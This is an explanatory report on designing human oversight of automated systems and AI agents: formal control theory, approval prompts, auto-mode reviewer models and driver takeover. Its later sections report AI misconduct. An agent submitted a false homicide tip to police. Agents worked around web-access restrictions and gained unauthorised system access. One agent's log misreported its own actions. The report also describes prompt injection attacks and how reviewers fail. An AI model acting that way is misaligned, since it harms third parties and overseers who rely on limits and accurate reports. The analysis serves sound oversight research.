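This leaves five states out of eight. The driver needs to know the exact gear in low but can ignore it in medium and high. A designer could add a gear indicator that works only in low. The designer could also change the transmission so that pushing the lever up from low always selects medium. The driver would then need to distinguish only three states.

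Heymann and Degani's procedure can produce several user models of the same smallest size. The designer then has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easiest to explain.

### Full control

Combéfis and Pecheur, computer scientists at the Université catholique de Louvain, developed this approach into a general condition called full control. They divide events into three types. A command is something the user does, such as pushing the lever. An observation is something the system does and the user notices, such as an audible gear change. An internal event is something the system does without the user noticing.

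Take any sequence of commands and observations that both the system and the user model allow. Let *s* be a state the system could be in after this sequence, and let *u* be a state the user model could be in. The user model gives full control if, after every such sequence,

*A*<sub>c</sub>(*s*) = *A*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) and *A*<sub>o</sub>(*s*) ⊆ *A*<sub>o</sub>(*u*)

where *A*<sub>c</sub> is the set of commands available next and *A*<sub>o</sub> is the set of observations that could come next. In other words, the user always knows exactly which commands will work, and nothing the system visibly does next comes as a surprise.

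The condition is stricter about commands because a user who relies on a missing command may be unable to act. Combéfis and Pecheur treat an observation that never comes as indefinitely delayed, which is reasonable for a gear change but too lenient for some kinds of oversight. A rider whose model includes the message "help is on its way" may wait a long time in a car that never sends it.

A program can check full control by running the system and the user model together and searching for a reachable pair of states that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the events leading to that pair show the designer how the problem could arise in use.

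For some systems, no user model gives full control, however detailed it is. Suppose that after parking, a car sometimes lets the rider open the door and sometimes only lets the rider call support, with no visible difference. No manual could tell the rider which command will work. If the car instead sometimes beeped and sometimes flashed its lights, with the same commands available either way, the rider could be ready for both.

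Combéfis and Pecheur make this distinction precise by defining when two states are equivalent. The states must offer the same commands, and each command must lead to equivalent states. An observation may be possible in only one state, but any observation possible in both must lead to equivalent states. An internal event in one state must be matched in the other by internal events or by no change.

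A smallest full-control model exists if all states the system can reach through the same visible sequence are equivalent. The designer can then build it by merging equivalent states. If the system fails this test, the designer has to display the hidden difference or remove it.

Combéfis and Pecheur tried the method on an air conditioner, which they modelled from its user manual. Merging reduced 154 states and 885 transitions to 27 states and 150 transitions. The user could ignore the fan speed, the swing of the air vents, and whether the machine was cooling. The temperature setting had to stay, because the "up" button is unavailable at the highest temperature. If the button accepted the press and did nothing, the setting could be left out of the model too.

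Most owners would want to see the temperature setting anyway, but full control guarantees only that users know which buttons work. Combéfis and Pecheur therefore let the designer label states with modes, and they add a separate requirement that the user model always indicate the correct mode. This requirement is essentially Heymann and Degani's rule against error states.

The additional requirement matters a great deal for oversight. A robotaxi waiting at a traffic light and one that is stuck may give the rider the same buttons with the same effects, so full control alone would let the designer merge the two states. The designer has to decide whether the rider needs to know the difference, since this can't be calculated.

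The method also assumes that the operator never misses an observation. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, note that they do not model an operator who misses one through distraction. This is a serious limitation, because pilots often miss automatic mode changes. A driver who misses one gear change in low will be wrong about the gear, and perhaps about what the lever does, until something corrects the mistake. An indicator is much safer in practice than hearing each change, because the driver can look at it again, but the method treats the two as equivalent.

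### Which requirements a supervisor can enforce

Users who understand a system perfectly may still be unable to keep it safe, because some events happen whatever they do. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, can be used to calculate which requirements a supervisor can enforce. The supervisor, usually a program, monitors the events in a system and can prevent, or "disable", some of them. Starting a machine is typically a controllable event, while a breakdown is uncontrollable.

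Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, and let *K* be the sequences the designer wants to allow. If a sequence is in *K*, so is every beginning of it. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* states that a supervisor can restrict the system to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and observable.

*K* is controllable if

*K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

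where Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of uncontrollable events and *K*Σ<sub>u</sub> means an allowed sequence followed by one of them. In other words, no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. *K* is observable if the supervisor never has to permit an event after one sequence and forbid it after another that looks the same.

When a requirement is not controllable, the supervisor has to be stricter and intervene earlier. If the supervisor can see every event, there is always a single least restrictive way to do this, although in the worst case it forbids everything.

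Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is one-way and lets through only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can close all of them except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. There are 25 combinations of rooms, but the least restrictive supervisor needs only two internal states, so a correct controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. If the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor keeps the mouse shut in, and if the mouse leaves first, it keeps the cat shut in.

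Another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples comes closer to calculating which controls are unnecessary. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections, and they must never be in the same section at the same time. Stoplights can hold them back, but the supervisor can't detect one of the crossings between sections. The calculated supervisor makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first has reached the last section, and it leaves one of the stoplights unused.

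The designer could remove that light without changing how this supervisor works. But a detector at the unobserved crossing might let the second vehicle follow more closely, and the light might then be useful. A control can therefore seem unnecessary simply because the information needed to use it is missing.

If no supervisor can enforce a requirement with a given set of controls and displays, a human using them can't guarantee it either. Even when a supervisor could enforce the requirement, a person may be too slow or inattentive to do so. The theory fits some controls better than others. Refusing an agent permission to act clearly disables an event, but a pilot who takes over and flies the aircraft causes events, which a supervisor in the basic theory cannot do.

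### An email agent with six states

Both kinds of calculation can be worked by hand for a small agent that answers one email.

| State | What is happening | Commands available |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent reads the message and earlier correspondence | Stop |
| Drafting | The agent writes a reply | Stop |
| Awaiting approval | The agent waits for the user | Approve, return for changes, stop |
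| Sending | The approved reply waits in a queue for ten seconds | Stop |
| Sent | The mail server has the reply | None |
| Stopped | The job has ended with nothing sent | None |

The program shows a "draft ready" notice when the agent starts waiting for approval and a "sent" notice when the reply leaves the queue. It shows nothing when the agent goes from reading to drafting. If the user returns a draft, the agent goes back to drafting.

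Finding the smallest full-control model starts with grouping the states by their commands. Reading, drafting and sending have only the stop command. Awaiting approval has three commands, and sent and stopped have none. In the first group, stop always leads to the stopped state. The "draft ready" notice can come only from drafting and the "sent" notice only from sending, but the user model may include both throughout the group. No group needs splitting, so three states are enough: "working", "waiting for you" and "finished".

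This would be a poor display, because "finished" could mean that the reply has gone out or that it never will. If the user must know whether an email has gone out, the last group splits in two and the model has four states. If the user must also know when stop is the last chance to prevent the email, sending needs its own state, which makes five. The designer can still merge reading and drafting.

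The next table lists what happens if the designer removes one item at a time. It assumes that the user wants no email to go out without approval, and none to go out after they press stop.

| Item removed | What happens | Can the designer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between reading and drafting on the display | The same command works in the same way | Yes |
| "Draft ready" notice | New commands become available without any sign | No |
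| "Sent" notice | Stop becomes unavailable without any sign | No |
| Return for changes | The user has to restart the job to correct a bad draft | Yes, but it wastes work |
| Approve | An email can go out without consent | No |
| Queue | An email can go out after the user presses stop | No |
| Stop | The user cannot end the job or cancel an approved email | Only if neither matters |

Without the "sent" notice, no user model gives full control, because an event the user cannot see removes the stop command. The designer could hide this problem by leaving the stop button lit in every state and having it do nothing once the job is over. The system would then pass the full-control test, as with the air conditioner's "up" button. It would still fail the requirement that the user know whether the email has gone out, and a user could press stop and wrongly believe the email had been cancelled.

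If the approval control is removed, drafts go straight into the queue. An attentive user could read each one there and press stop within ten seconds, but a user away from the screen would miss it. Ramadge and Wonham's basic theory models the order of events but not their timing, so it allows for the email leaving before the user reacts. If stop is the only control, the user can guarantee that no email goes out without approval only by stopping the agent before it finishes any draft, so the agent never sends anything.

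Without the queue, the program hands the email to the mail server as soon as the user approves it. Delivery is then an uncontrollable event, so pressing stop a moment later can't prevent it. The stop button therefore depends on the queue, even though the queue isn't itself a button.

If the only requirement is that no email goes out without approval, the approval step can enforce it alone, so the calculation leaves out the stop control. But without that control, an agent could keep reading indefinitely and run up a large bill. The calculation accounts for this danger only if someone includes it in the requirements.

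### Supervising the layer around an agent

The supervisor for a real agent can be part of the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control theory to this software. When the language model proposes an action, the software carries it out only if it recognises the action, a separate validator accepts the action's details, any prerequisites (such as an approval) are in place, and the supervisor permits the action.

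The agent's actions are controllable in this scheme because the layer can block them. Tool results, outside incidents and human decisions are uncontrollable. Human decisions fall in this group because the layer can request approval but cannot make the overseer give it.

Gu and Zhu represent an approval as something that the agent uses up. The number of unspent approvals is

unspent = initial + given − used ≥ 0

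If the agent starts with no approvals and each approval covers only one action, the agent can never carry out more approved actions than the user has approved. If the program instead recorded consent as a simple "approved" setting, one approval could release all ten replies that the email agent had waiting to send. The layer can also tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the item, so that the agent can't get one draft approved and send another.

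One test of the scheme used a model of an agent that releases new software. The supervisor can't prevent incidents, which can freeze all releases at any time. The calculation showed that releases could be safe only if the supervisor could still refuse a step after the rollout had begun. Otherwise a release could go live during a freeze. Splitting the rollout into two phases provides such a step, just as the queue does for the email agent.

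Gu and Zhu also found that the least restrictive supervisor may not be the least disruptive one. When the supervisor refuses an action, the model may simply try again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. They prove that, measured by these extra calls, the least restrictive supervisor can be worse than a stricter safe one by any factor.

In the software example, the agent has to run tests and a security scan, in either order, before a release. Suppose it tends to request the release too early, but only after running the tests. Requiring the scan first avoids some refused requests, because the agent will have completed both checks by the time it has run the tests. For the agent Gu and Zhu modelled, this is worthwhile if the probability of an early request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%. Designers who want to interrupt the work as little as possible should therefore count the refusals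 a rule will cause as well as the actions it forbids.

### What the calculations leave out

All these methods except the simple count need a known, finite model of the system. Nobody has a usable one for a large language model or a neural network that drives a car. Engineers can examine the network's code and the numbers inside it, but they can't list the situations it distinguishes or everything it might do in each.

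The layer around a language model is easier to describe because it has a limited set of tools, permissions and approvals. The model can propose any action, but the layer carries out only those on its list. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, likewise places the formal guarantee in a certified component outside the language model. According to the survey, the central open challenge is combining such safeguards into a complete system with an end-to-end guarantee. Cars are harder to treat this way because refusing an action doesn't stop a moving vehicle, and a safe response depends on what other traffic does.

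Even a known system can be too large to analyse. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so ten components with four states each have more than a million combinations. When Combéfis and colleagues tried to analyse an autopilot model built at NASA, their techniques could not handle the full version.

A calculation that is correct for the model can also be wrong for the real system. Gu and Zhu prove that their guarantee holds for the real system under four assumptions: the layer's record is accurate at the start, it stays accurate as the agent works, the list of forbidden states includes every unsafe state, and no action or outside event bypasses the layer.

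Each assumption can fail in an ordinary way. The layer might start with an approval that nobody gave, or the list of forbidden states might omit a leaked password. The agent might find a way to run commands without going through the layer. The software that translates the agent's requests is the most error-prone part. For example, it might record the deletion of a company's live database as the deletion of a test copy.

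The supervisor also doesn't evaluate content. It can guarantee that the email agent waits for approval and sends each approved draft only once, but if the user approves a fraudulent email without reading it, the agent will send it without violating the guarantee.

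## Approving, interrupting and redirecting software agents

Software can make an agent wait for a user's approval, but it has no way to ensure that the user reads what they are approving. Users can also stop an agent partway through a task or give it new instructions. Developers therefore have to decide which of these controls to show users, and how often.

### The controls in Claude Code and Cursor

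Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets its user step in at several points. Before it starts, it can present a plan for the user to accept or reject. During the work, it can ask permission for individual steps, such as running a command. The user can also interrupt it and type a correction. Users and their employers can set rules in advance, such as always allowing a particular command or forbidding the agent to send data to certain places.

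Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how some of these limits work. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, because programmers can restore earlier versions of their files. Most actions that reach outside the folder are checked. Users can list the websites, storage and company systems they trust, and by default the list contains only the project. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer and the network, is a firmer limit, but someone has to configure it for each new task.

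Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve every command and file edit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would run in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. In late October the company extended this to most of its other apps. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have similar modes. Users who want step-by-step approval in Claude Code now have to choose it.

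### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users were already moving away from step-by-step approval before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

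Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

The figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving. Another possible explanation is that users who get a prompt before each command can correct the agent by refusing, while those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it.

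A rough calculation shows how much this third explanation could account for. Suppose that experience made nobody more watchful and only raised the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40%. If sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns with approvals on and 21% with them off:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons, and closer attention may be one of them.

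But a higher rate doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. For example, two users might each interrupt 9 turns out of 100, during which the agent makes three serious mistakes. One user could catch all three mistakes while the other catches none, having interrupted only because the agent was slow.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The table gives the most common reasons.

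| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
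| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users clearly told the agent something about its work in only about a third of the interruptions. Some of these users were adding information, and others had caught a mistake.

Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the agent has improved, and more can mean that users are alert or that the agent is worse. Judging the oversight requires knowing how many harmful actions the agent attempted and how many of them the user stopped.

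An agent's own pauses usefully supplement user controls. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A question can alert users to a decision they didn't know the agent was making. However, an agent asks only if it recognises that it is unsure, so one that mistakes a shared database for its own private copy may empty it without asking.

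Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

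If 0.8% of an agent's tool calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 1,000 calls overnight takes eight actions that nobody can undo. These are enough to do real damage, but a user could review all of them by answering eight prompts instead of a thousand.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve one prompt after another tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's own account of how it built auto mode, and this is the figure most often cited for approval fatigue. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

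Neither number proves that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, an attentive user will approve 97% of them. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them is more informative. A plan appears once and concerns what the user wants, so the user has a reason to read it. Many of those rejections were presumably about preferences rather than dangers, but they show that people will object when a question seems worth answering.

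Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

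The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its alternative was better.

Ignoring prompts may be sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user has to read for nearly three hours to catch a single dangerous command. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Adding too many prompts may therefore lead users to switch them all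 off, including the important ones.

### Letting a second model approve

In auto mode, a second model answers most of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, this model receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The program withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the second model toward a bad decision. It also withholds what the agent has read, because a web page may contain hostile instructions.

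The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking and by itself would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. If this check flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully, which reduces that share to 0.4%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent went further than its user wanted, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. When the system missed a case, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

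In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%. A tired person checking the same stream of commands would therefore add very little to an automated reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

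Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. At Anthropic's request, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. Even with all permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Watching the browser may not help much against these attacks, since the hidden text doesn't have to be visible on the screen.

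Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

The user still makes several decisions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if no user is available. The reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone also has to decide which places the agent may trust and what it must never do.

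One weakness of this arrangement is that the first version of the reviewer was itself a Claude model. An agent and a reviewer with similar training might misread a request in the same way, and then neither would alert the user.

### Finding errors after the agent has finished

After letting an agent run, many people check its work using a log of its actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well this works for Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web for its user. Users can edit its plan, approve consequential actions and take over the browser. The log combines descriptions of each step with screenshots. All participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company.

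In the first study, twelve people each had the agent do three tasks at once: order a pizza, collect all of a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

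The participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the justification and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

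People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is natural because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the steps but not the price.

The third study linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the linked interface, a difference of only two correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages work out to 13 of the 24 wrong answers caught with each interface, so the whole improvement came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers.

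Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident in their incorrect judgment, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick.

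The studies are small, but the missed errors suggest that users may not catch an agent's mistakes in a final check. These participants knew that their only job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one, and could look things up. Someone who returns to a finished task between meetings will probably do worse. The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, because it can reveal choices the user never knew the agent had made. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices.

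### How people step in

Correcting an agent while it works avoids some of these problems, but people do it in very different ways. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as looking up used cars, and chose the other ten themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on the tasks people chose.

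The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they did so, and how often they then gave control back to the agent. They used these measurements to sort the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened at all.
- Hands-on users intervened often, usually late in the task, and sometimes returned control.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and consistently returned control.
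- Takeover users intervened seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the sorting program to find four groups, so that number is partly their choice, and with 20 people the groups are small. The differences still matter for design, because a collaborative user needs a quick way to correct the agent and let it continue, while a takeover user mainly needs to see how far the agent has got.

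Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to help with parts of websites the agent couldn't operate, and to make it follow their preferences. When they stepped in over preferences, the agent had often done nothing wrong. Some participants didn't think to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. No approval step before the agent started could have caught the missing preference, because participants would have approved their own incomplete request.

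Redirection lets users clarify what they want after seeing what the agent is doing. A yes-or-no prompt is poorly suited to this. When Magentic-UI asked for approval, four of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative instead. Four also wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, change it, and let the agent continue from there. Going back works only if the agent has done nothing irreversible since that step.

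Instructions in ordinary language are flexible but imprecise. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An enforced limit on what the agent can delete is much less flexible, but it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the request. It makes sense to use instructions for preferences and enforced limits for anything the agent must never do.

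Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene, so that an agent could pause and ask. Their predictions were 61–63% more accurate than those of untrained models, and people rated an agent that used them 36.8% more useful. Such an agent should be more pleasant to work with, but it learns when people intervene, which may differ from when they should. If users habitually miss a certain kind of error, the agent will learn not to pause for it. The researchers also left the hands-off users out of the training data, though these users most need an agent that asks at the right time.

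### An agent that nobody was watching

All these interventions require a person to be present. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a case in which nobody was. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

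According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

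An instant stop button would not have prevented this tip, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Requiring approval before the agent submitted a form would have prevented it even with nobody there, because the agent would have kept waiting for an answer. Waiting indefinitely is fine in a test run on random websites.

Limits on web access can also fail. In other cases in the same report, Claude used link shorteners to get around restrictions in its web-fetching tool, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and describes most of them as "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. A user who sets a limit may expect the agent to stop and ask when it reaches that limit, but a persistent agent looks for a way around it.

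People can't close this gap by reading more logs, because there are far too many. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 records. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in records the first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged.

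A faster method is to let software stop the agent before alerting a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor would probably have missed the police tip, though, because that model was supposed to be online. For now, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

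### Regulating the interface

If companies can choose defaults under which nobody is watching the agent, governments might require certain controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues propose regulating agents partly through their user interfaces. They examined agent systems and derived six design patterns that a rule could require, such as letting users edit an agent's memory.

This approach is attractive because a rule about the user interface also forces changes to the system behind it. A company can't offer a working page for editing memories unless it stores them in a form people can read and makes the agent use the edited version. Officials can also inspect an interface much more easily than a neural network.

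A company could comply fully with a law requiring specific controls while giving users very little real oversight. If a law required a person to approve every action, Claude Code's old default would have satisfied it, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of interaction, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company would prefer to avoid mandates, but its evidence against step-by-step approval is fairly strong.

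A regulator could instead require a result. Inspectors could plant dangerous actions in realistic sessions and check that the user and the software together stop a given share of them. A company would then get credit for a good automated reviewer but not for prompts that nobody reads. Redirection would be harder to test this way, because only the user knows whether the agent is now doing what they want. Some controls are easy enough to provide that a regulator could require them outright. For example, every agent should have a documented stop control, which some agents in Staufer and colleagues' index lacked.

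### Which approvals to keep

An approval prompt is worth showing if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the user would catch it, *H* is the harm that would remain after any repair, and *c* is the value of the user's time plus the loss from the delay.

Suppose that reading an approval prompt takes ten seconds of a user's time at $60 an hour, or about 17 cents, and that the user catches half of the harmful actions. An agent asks to delete a file that has a backup. If one such deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and restoring the file costs $5 of work, the prompt prevents a quarter of a cent of harm on average. The agent then asks to email 4,000 customers. If one such email in 500 is wrong and a wrong one does $10,000 of damage, the prompt prevents an average of $10 of harm.

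Like every needless prompt, the first one also makes the user less likely to read the next. If a long run of trivial prompts lowers *d* from 50% to 5%, the prompt about the customer email is still worth showing, but it prevents only $1 of harm instead of $10.

The harm from an agent's action depends mostly on whether the user can reverse it and how many people it affects. The table applies these two criteria to some common actions.

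| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Whom it reaches | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Yes, from an earlier version | The user | No prompt |
| Deleting files that have no backup | No | The user, perhaps colleagues | Approval |
| Sending a message or form the user did not ask for | No | Outsiders | Approval of the exact text |
| Making a small purchase | Often, through a refund | The user | A spending limit, with approval above it |
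| Changing a database that customers rely on | Sometimes | Many people | Approval, after an automated check |
| Sending secrets outside the company | No | Potentially anyone | A block that only the user can bypass |

A plan for a long job should also require the user's approval, even if every step is reversible. Approval takes one prompt, people seem to read it, and catching a misunderstanding at that stage can save hours of work.

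Requiring approval can also cause delays. If an agent reaches an irreversible action at 2 a.m., it may sit idle until morning. It can avoid most of this delay by preparing all the emails or deletions first and presenting them together at the end, although a user may skim a list of 200 items just as they would skim 200 prompts. Listing the few unusual items first, such as an email to someone the user has never written to, would make a short review more useful.

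Approvals cover only the actions a designer or reviewer recognised as risky in advance. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not cover forms, and a list of actions needing approval could easily have the same gap. Users therefore still need to be able to interrupt and redirect an agent. When no user is present, the agent should have access only to systems where correcting its mistakes can wait until someone checks its work.

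## Taking over by hand or from a distance

A user who loses patience with an agent can pause it and finish the job by hand. Riders in a driverless taxi seldom have this choice, because many can't drive and the car may have no steering wheel. Takeover is also the hardest control to use well, because it requires skill and up-to-date knowledge of the situation. A stop button requires much less of both. Whether designers can leave takeover out depends on what happens if nobody takes over.

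### The hardest moments with the least practice

Automation tends to make takeovers rarer and harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has little to do while the plant runs normally but must step in when something goes wrong, which is when the work is most difficult.

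Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. After years of only watching a machine, an experienced operator may control it like a novice. The oscillation also makes the original fault harder to find, because the operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

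The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Practice helps, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has anticipated. Operators of reliable systems get so little practice that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines can make that investment, but private car owners are unlikely to attend a simulator session every six months.

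### Takeover times in automated cars

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car requests a takeover, or a hazard appears, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in these times at a constant speed.

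| Mean takeover time | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s (shortest) | 9 m | 20 m |
| 2.72 s (average) | 36 m | 79 m |
| 19.79 s (longest) | 265 m | 575 m |

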